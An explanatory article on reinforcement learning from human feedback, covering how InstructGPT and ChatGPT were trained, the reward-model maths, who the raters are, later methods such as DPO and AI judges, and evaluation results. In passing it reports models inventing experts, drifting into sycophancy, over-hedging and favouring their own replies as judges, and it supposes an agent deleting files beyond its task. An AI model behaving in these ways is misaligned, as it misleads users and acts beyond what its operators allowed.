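# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in chatbots: why it mattered commercially and which everyday harms it reduces

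## What a chatbot is before and after training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of which reply is better. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. On its own, it works as a kind of autocomplete. OpenAI used RLHF to help turn such a program into ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People have since claimed that chatbots could not have become a business without RLHF, and that it protects ordinary users from a good deal of abuse, bad advice and falsehood. Assessing either claim requires knowing what the model is like before this training and what the training changes.

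### What a text predictor does with a question

A language model first learns from web pages, books and computer code. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the researcher Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in the text, the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure has no rule that a question should be answered. On the web an answer often follows a question, but on a worksheet or an exam paper the next line is usually another question.

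OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a further-trained version of the company's GPT-3 model, and compared how the two models responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT's reply started with people going to the moon. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

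*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, gives more such pairs. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French. InstructGPT began a story, with the frog looking for a time machine. Given a few lines of code and a question about what one list in it was for, GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options labelled A to D. InstructGPT gave an explanation, though it was not wholly correct. GPT-3 did answer the code question on about half of its tries, so the difference is partly in reliability.

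Newer and far stronger models behave in the same way before anyone trains them to converse. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, which fits OpenAI's description of its own training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI said this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Lambert thinks this description fits light training best. Developers now spend much more on the later stages, which change far more than a model's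 manner.

In another pair of responses from Ouyang and colleagues, the trained model also does badly. The question was "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 continued with another question, about what one can learn from socks, and then with a mock-spiritual dialogue in which socks taste of enlightenment and enlightenment tastes of smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote a tidy paragraph saying that there is no clear answer, but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, while others think it has to do with refuelling the body. It added that hard scientific evidence is lacking and that each person must decide why eating socks is important to them.

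This reply is clearly better conversation than GPT-3's nonsense, but it is arguably worse as information. GPT-3's answer would fool nobody, while this one cites experts who do not exist and makes a silly premise seem respectable through its measured tone. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data held too few questions with false premises. They also noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much in general, and thought this was partly because they had told the people judging the replies to reward humility about what one can know.

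The researchers chose the prompts in these pairs to illustrate particular behaviours, but they did not select among the outputs. They also gave GPT-3 the bare question, without the framing text that puts such a model into a question-answering mode. GPT-3 could do many of these tasks if the user knew how to word the prompt.

### Names for the stages

The GPT-3 in these comparisons is a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. *Post-training* is all the training after the base model is finished. In 2022 it consisted of a few steps, and by 2026 the leading developers were running many rounds of it.

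*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. The chatbot learns to imitate good replies to sample prompts, token by token. People write these replies, though now another model often does. Through this training, the chatbot first gets into the habit of answering questions.

RLHF starts from comparisons instead of examples. People called *raters* look at two or more replies to the same prompt and mark which is best. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and gives each reply a score. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. This approach is useful because people can often recognise a good reply that they would struggle to write themselves, let alone define in a formula.

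*Preference training* is the wider family of methods that learn from judgements of better and worse replies. Besides RLHF, it includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, and training in which an AI model judges the replies. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI. People still provide some of it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model).

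Another part of post-training doesn't use preferences. For mathematics and programming, a developer can reward the model whenever a checking program finds that the answer is right or the code works. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from this method, which is easy to confuse with RLHF because both use reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT went through SFT and then RLHF, so the frog story and the sock paragraph show the combined effect of both. Any comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot has the same weakness as evidence about RLHF. According to Lambert, SFT supplies the question-and-answer format, and RLHF adds most of the warmth, layout and polish that people now expect. Isolating RLHF's contribution requires comparing the finished model with the same model after SFT alone.

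### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks where nobody could write down a suitable scoring rule. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and robot simulations, and asked which clip was better. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, in less than an hour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. With 5,000 comparisons, the researchers could change the style of the model's prose, and people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarization. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the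 source, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a large, carefully collected set of comparisons and produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from single tasks to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote. In January 2022 the company made the resulting model, InstructGPT, the default for developers who used its service. It released ChatGPT in November. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with slightly different data collection. For the SFT stage, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

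### Two senses of "RLHF"

After ChatGPT, people began to use "RLHF" for more than the procedure. In the narrow sense, it still means reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human comparisons. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), a paper on errors in preference data, uses the narrow sense and presents DPO as an alternative to RLHF. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the narrow sense and lists RLHF as one of four ways to use preference data. Another is SFT on the replies that people preferred.

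In the broad sense, RLHF means any training on human preferences, and sometimes on those of AI models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on RLHF that covers DPO, several of its variants and feedback from AI models. Lambert defines RLHF as one part of preference training but acknowledges that in everyday use the term refers to several overlapping methods. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, interest in post-training was largely about RLHF.

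Much of the disagreement about how important RLHF is comes from mixing these senses. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open chatbots from 2023, learned from preferences through DPO. People who agree about the models themselves can still cite them as evidence that a good chatbot can do without RLHF, if they use the term narrowly, or as evidence of how much RLHF achieves, if they use it broadly.

Keeping these terms separate helps distinguish two disputes. The first is whether SFT is enough. According to Lambert, many companies believed so after ChatGPT's release, and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase (instruction tuning is another name for SFT). This view rejects every kind of preference training, so the success of either DPO or reinforcement learning is evidence against it. The second, more technical dispute is whether reinforcement learning beats DPO. Lambert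 says in his lecture that DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and that reinforcement learning generally does better, though the evidence is mixed. The first dispute matters much more for the claim about business, because a company that used DPO instead of reinforcement learning would still depend on people's preferences.

### Everyday safety

"Safety" in AI can mean anything from politeness to the prevention of biological attacks, so the claim about protection also needs a boundary. The harms meant here are everyday ones. For example, someone asks for help with a job application and gets an insult. A parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a feverish child and gets a dose several times too high. A student asks for a source and gets the title of an article that doesn't exist. Someone describes a plan to put the family's savings into a friend's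 failing restaurant, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. Someone else writes that there is no point in going on, and the chatbot replies with a cheerful list of hobbies.

*Everyday safety* means protecting ordinary users, in ordinary conversations, from harm of this sort, caused by the chatbot's replies. None of these five people is trying to make the chatbot misbehave. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users above all to report harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions".

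Raters can spot some of the five harms more easily than others. An insult is obvious, but a wrong dosage looks the same as a right one to a rater who does not know the answer, and a rater may enjoy reading praise for a bad plan. There is no reason to expect one training method to reduce all five harms equally, and measurements on current models show that they have changed unevenly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed markedly less hallucination (inventing facts) and less *sycophancy* (agreement or flattery where accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else) than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but that replies with an excessively discouraging or moralizing tone had become slightly more common.

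Deliberate misuse by skilled attackers lies outside everyday safety. When someone spends days working around a chatbot's refusals to get help with a weapon, the danger comes from the user, and the likely victims are other people. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also be easier to misuse. The defences are different too. The measures that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists against help with chemical and biological weapons include separate models that screen conversations in real time, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses, but not preference training.

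Harm from AI systems acting on their own is also a separate matter. An AI agent with access to a company's computers might never write an offensive or false sentence and still delete files that nobody asked it to touch. Anthropic assesses the most serious dangers of this kind, along with those from weapons, under a policy for catastrophic risks.

One borderline case is a person in despair who asks a chatbot which dose of a drug is lethal. How the chatbot handles this is a question of everyday safety, because the user is the person at risk and the request takes no skill or deception, even though an attacker might also ask for dangerous information.

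## How human comparisons are turned into a chatbot's behaviour

Raters in RLHF read a chatbot's replies and record which ones are better, and training then uses those records to change how the model writes. Ouyang and colleagues described how they did this for InstructGPT, and Lambert calls their recipe the foundation of modern RLHF. Developers have added many stages since 2022, but the main steps are easiest to see in the original recipe.

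### Collecting demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged text that might upset someone, ranked replies from best to worst and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a rough cutoff, so the contractors they hired already tended to judge text as they did.

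Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an early version of InstructGPT on an OpenAI web page. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal details and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer. At first, though, the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because people rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, each giving the reply they thought the model should produce. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, going through them 16 times, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but raters liked its replies better with further passes.

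Another 33,000 prompts were for comparisons. For each prompt, a contractor read four to nine replies, rated each one on a scale of one to seven, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked them all. Ranking saves time because ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers kept the remaining 31,000 prompts, which all came from customers and had no human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

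### From rankings to scores

The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of probabilities for the next token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest chatbot trained with it had 175 billion, but Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

To connect scores with choices, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each reply has a score *r*, and that a rater's chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

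$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the raters really made come out as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

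Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the reply the rater preferred and *y_l* the one ranked lower. *K* is the number of replies in the ranking, *D* the collection of comparisons and θ the reward model's parameters. For a single pair, the loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred reply 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so training corrects the model most when it ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin.

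The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the result. The researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Reducing a reply to one score loses information. If half the raters strongly prefer a blunt answer and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one, the reward model will give the two replies equal scores, just as it would if no rater had a preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target. For instance, they thought a developer might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

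### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, the chatbot replies to one of the 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the reply. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the chatbot's parameters slightly according to that score. InstructGPT wrote 256,000 replies in this way, about eight for each prompt, and no person had to read them.

Raising the score is risky if nothing else counts. The reward model has learned only from the sort of replies that raters ranked, and a chatbot that moves far enough away from these can find text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, and the chatbot's training maximizes

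$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In this objective, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π_start is the same probability before reinforcement learning (for InstructGPT, after SFT). The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour. InstructGPT's full objective also had a term for predicting ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 first learned from, which helped preserve older skills.

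A small example shows what this objective does. Suppose that before the reinforcement learning, a model answers a clumsily worded question rudely 20% of the time, evasively 50% of the time and helpfully 30% of the time. The reward model scores these replies at -2, 0 and 1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal solution for a fixed reward model: multiply each reply's starting share by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. With β = 1, this gives:

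| Reply | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share × exp(reward/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 20% | -2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2% |
| Evasive | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Helpful | 30% | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 61% |

The rude reply falls from one in five to one in fifty. It does not disappear, because exp(reward/β) is above zero for any finite reward. Always giving the helpful reply would score worse than the mixture in the table, because the last steps towards perfect behaviour add more penalty than reward. The mixture has an average reward of 0.57 and a penalty of 0.27, for a total of about 0.3. Always giving the helpful reply would bring a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.20, for a total of -0.20, which is lower than even the untrained mixture's -0.10.

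The outcome depends heavily on β. At β = 5 the rude reply keeps a share of 13%, while at β = 0.5 it drops to about 0.1%. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which the formula would leave practically nothing but the helpful reply. Real training does not reach this ideal because it runs for a limited time, and as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, the actual change also depends on the model's capacity and the optimization procedure. Whatever the value of β, bad replies also survive because a chatbot can be rude in countless ways, most of which never come up during training and so never get a score. The reward model also mistakenly scores some of those that do come up too high.

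Because training multiplies each reply's starting share, a reply that starts at zero stays there. A reply that the model almost never tries will hardly ever earn a reward. The method therefore needs a model that already gives decent replies some of the time, which is one reason SFT comes first.

Training can also amplify slight preferences among raters. If they choose one of two replies 53% of the time instead of 50%, the fitted gap between the scores is only 0.12. In the ideal solution, this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by 1.13 when β = 1, but by about 400 when β = 0.02. Real training falls well short of the second figure, but it can still turn a slight preference for some quality, such as agreement with the user, into a strong habit in the chatbot.

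### What comparisons teach that demonstrations cannot

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert credits much of the success of comparisons to the fact that judging a reply is easier than writing one. Even when both replies contain errors, the comparison helps train the model if the preferred reply is clearer or less wrong.

Demonstrations also contain no examples of what to avoid. SFT makes each token of a polite answer more likely, but nothing in the data marks a rude answer as bad. A comparison identifies a worse reply as well as a better one. The score also applies to the whole reply, which matters for faults that no single word reveals, such as a polite answer that never gets to the point.

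The other advantage is that the chatbot gets corrected on its own mistakes. During SFT, it always predicts the next token of a competent writer's text, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd phrase early in a reply puts it in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, which makes further errors more likely. Lambert discusses this mismatch, known as exposure bias, in connection with training one model on another's output. In an idealized analysis, the total error can grow with the square of a text's length if the learner sees only its teacher's text, but only in proportion to the length if the teacher also corrects the learner's own attempts. Lambert treats this result as an analogy for language models because they don't exactly meet its assumptions.

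Comparisons can penalise faults that demonstrations don't contain, such as invented references. No conscientious contractor would put one in a demonstration, but when the model invents one, a rater who notices can rank that reply below an honest one. Developers therefore prefer to collect comparisons on replies from the model they are training or a closely related one. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of theirs on replies from their SFT models and some on replies from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert considers such comparisons particularly important but concedes that there is little public evidence for this.

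### Whose preferences the model learns

Raters sometimes disagree about which reply is better, so the "human preferences" often mentioned in descriptions of RLHF are not a single set. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group of contractors, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random between two replies would give 50% agreement.

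This 73% agreement rate is unrelated to the 73% for a score gap of 1. If all pairs were equally hard and raters chose independently, it would mean that each rater picked the more popular reply about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and many are close calls. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' choices and tested them on other raters' choices. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. The models had therefore learned something more general than the quirks of particular raters, at least among people hired through the same two companies.

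These people were not representative of the wider population. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and over a third had a master's degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. At least 96% of the training data was in English. In most cases the researchers could afford only one rater per comparison, so the result depended on a single person's view.

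OpenAI's own preferences influenced the rankings through its instructions to raters. While collecting training data, the company told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because the researchers said they cared most about these. They had put off the difficult question of when the model should refuse. The same contractors could therefore rank the same two replies differently under the two sets of instructions, even if their own opinions hadn't changed.

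The evaluation instructions were detailed. Raters were not supposed to assume that "football" meant the American game. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply was supposed to reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Raters could prefer a much more helpful reply even if it was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy and medical or legal advice. Raters who were unsure about an unusual case could ask the researchers in a shared chat room.

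Customers also influenced the model's behaviour, because they supplied most of the comparison prompts. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had drawn its early customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. They also noted that a business may want things its users do not, such as more time spent on its platform. They claimed only to have fitted the model to a particular group of people for a particular application, not that this group was the right one.

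### What developers have changed since 2022

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It uses the formula from the three-reply example in reverse, working out rewards from changes in probability. In that example, the helpful reply's share roughly doubled, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.7. The rude reply's share fell to a tenth of its starting value, which gives a logarithm of -2.3. The two logarithms differ by 3, which matches the gap between the replies' rewards of 1 and -2. For any two replies, the difference between these logarithms, multiplied by β, is therefore the reward gap implied by the chatbot's probabilities. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the gap between the reward model's scores, and adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the raters' choices.

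Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes training much simpler, since the chatbot does not have to write new replies and have them scored during training. But DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, often from other models, so it does less to correct the chatbot's own mistakes. Developers can partly make up for this by collecting pairs from their own model, as the makers of Tülu 3 did with about a million. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage over DPO for reasons that are hard to identify, but according to Lambert it seems to fix a model's minor flaws while doing little damage to its other abilities.

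A second change is to have an AI model do the judging. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and an AI model applies them. First, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a principle (for example, that it should not encourage violence) and rewrites it. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers with SFT. Next, an AI model uses a principle to pick the better of two replies, and these choices replace the raters' choices in training the reward model. Anthropic still uses the method. People's preferences still shape the result, but through the written principles and whatever the judging model has learned, instead of through tens of thousands of separate rankings.

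The main attraction of AI judgements is price. Lambert puts one human preference label at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Human labels are noisy, but their errors lean less in any one direction. AI labels are more consistent, so a bias in the judge affects the whole dataset and passes into the chatbot. For example, AI judges tend to rate their own replies higher than those of other models. Some experiments suggest that sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge works best.

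Since late 2024, developers have also used AI judges to mark replies against a rubric, a checklist written for one prompt. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts from different cultures. The rubric includes hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, and looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity.

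Developers use automatic checks for problems with a verifiable answer, and published recipes combine these checks with the older steps. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, then DPO on its million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave automatic checks a far larger role in its reasoning model R1, but added reward models for general preferences in the last stage. In 2026 several developers train separate specialist models, for mathematics or programming for instance, and use them as teachers for one final model. Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. According to Lambert, the makers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training.

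### The work that people still do

People still write the principles and many of the prompts, work on tasks at the edge of what models can do, and compare replies. Lambert describes buying comparisons as slow and wasteful. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers can expect to throw out much of the early data while they and the supplier work out the requirements. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

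Developers are also more secretive about human preference data than about most other parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. The largest recent public collections come from the chip company NVIDIA. Many companies see their human data as a major competitive advantage, which suggests they do not think cheap AI judgements can fully replace it. Outsiders cannot test this, because nobody has published how developers of the leading models divide the work between people and AI.

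In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. It reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the reviewer describes what the user was trying to achieve, then criticizes several versions of the reply and scores each from one to seven, the same scale that InstructGPT's raters used. The aims include less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language.

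The reviewers also mark down responses in which ChatGPT claims human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it has experience as a chef or knows what the user is going through. The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. A chatbot trained on their scores can therefore learn a good deal about tone but little about avoiding plausible falsehoods that an ordinary user would also miss. OpenAI may well have other teams that check factual accuracy.

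Most users probably do not expect a stranger to read their conversations. Reviewers see no usernames, and OpenAI filters out names, addresses and similar details, but it acknowledges that the filter misses some. Reviewers also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including location. The setting that permits this use is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also review conversations with its models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, this happens only if the user has chosen to help improve the models. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company works with contractors to improve its training data and limits the personal information they see.

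Evidence on raters' working conditions is patchy and varies a good deal from job to job. In the InstructGPT survey, nine in ten respondents said the pay was fair and none disagreed, while about a third found the work repetitive. But OpenAI ran the survey, and fewer than half of the contractors answered. One Project Lily reviewer in North America reported earning over $50 an hour, well above the usual rate for similar work in content moderation, but called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

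Eight days after the first investigation, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on other OpenAI projects, some with more than 10,000 contractors. Several workers had been fired for having an AI model do their work. Mercor, which supplies many of these contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had rated replies for various AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one.

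These forms of cheating would damage the data in different ways. If one rater in ten chose at random, an 88% preference would show up as 84%, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.7 instead of 2 between the two replies' scores, still in favour of the better one. Deliberate sabotage does more harm per rater, though the contractor who tried it doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other people. Covert use of AI may be the worst for a developer, who pays human rates for labels that contain an AI model's systematic errors and cannot easily tell that AI was used. OpenAI's contractors are told not to trust AI-detection software, so the people who check the work look for signs such as repeated words, too many dashes and suspicious speed.

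Raters' distress is another possible source of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not average it out. The paper does not test this hypothesis. Reports of violent and abusive material, high daily quotas, insecure contracts and little psychological support come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about the people who rank chatbot replies. However, some of them may do both kinds of work for the same suppliers, and ranking tasks can also include conversations about abuse or self-harm.

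## What the training did for usefulness

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often the trained model gives the better reply, which a few examples such as the frog story cannot show. Raters compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and with a model given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no RLHF. Their results are the original evidence that RLHF makes a chatbot more useful.

### The 2022 evaluation

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of the training data. Raters compared each model's replies with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. The rating screens shown in the paper do not identify which model wrote each reply.

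Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. For these customers' requests, the extra training helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

The test was somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the prompts as instructions for an early InstructGPT. The researchers repeated it with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. They also tried giving GPT-3 an introductory text with examples to help it follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour working with GPT-3 to write a version, and the team chose between them using the reward model's scores. With the chosen text, GPT-3 won 29% of its comparisons with InstructGPT, up from 15%.

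Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the preference probably wasn't just a result of the model learning its judges' tastes. Raters also found that InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and less often missed the point of the request altogether. It also made up facts less often.

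### How much each step added

Ouyang and colleagues rank the models from worst to best as GPT-3, GPT-3 with the introductory text, the SFT model and the models trained with RLHF. The Bradley-Terry formula, which links win rates to gaps between scores, gives a rough estimate of how far apart the models are.

| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT's win rate | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
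| GPT-3 with introductory text | 71% | 0.9 |
| SFT model | 73% | 1.0 |

By this estimate, SFT accounted for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and RLHF for the other 1.0. A good introductory text gained about 0.8 points without any training. That would put it slightly ahead of SFT, contrary to the paper's ranking, but the margins of error (four percentage points on the 71% and two on the 73%) are too wide to separate them. The calculation also assumes that raters' preferences are consistent from one pair of models to the next, which may not be true.

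The 73% is the best measure of what RLHF itself contributed, but it does not prove that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. The SFT model learned only from the demonstrations, while InstructGPT also learned from the rankings. More demonstrations might have closed part of the gap.

The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a review as positive or negative, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers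 wanted. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, which has no answer key, such as requests for a story about a bear who befriends a seal or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

### What a preference does not measure

The raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and they could not see where the reply would be used. They also had instructions to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, although real users write many such prompts.

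Raters also judge a reply when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. They can prefer one advertisement without knowing whether it would sell anything, or one set of career ideas without knowing how those careers would turn out. The 85% figure is good evidence that InstructGPT's replies looked more useful to careful readers. For writing tasks, this is close to what the customer is paying for, but for advice it is much weaker evidence of benefit.

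### The price in computing and in lost skills

The gain took little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 originally. The SFT model took 4.9. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second. The raters' wages were a separate cost.

The training also weakened some of the model's existing skills, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning also included training to predict ordinary text.

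| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible next event (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing ordinary text into the reinforcement learning restored most of the lost skills, and raters liked the replies about as much as before. For every reply the chatbot wrote during this training, it also trained on eight passages of ordinary text. A larger KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour, worked much less well. In experiments on the smallest model, the researchers raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value. The lost skills still did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply.

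The repair was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples and InstructGPT only 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so most of that loss probably came from learning to imitate demonstrations, not from RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues worried that the tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned with what users want.

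### What preference training adds now

Developers now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In his 2026 talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert says work on human preferences continues but changes more slowly and gets less of the industry's attention. In his textbook, he says preference training mainly teaches style and adds a little ability, while training on checkable tasks raises performance in areas such as mathematics.

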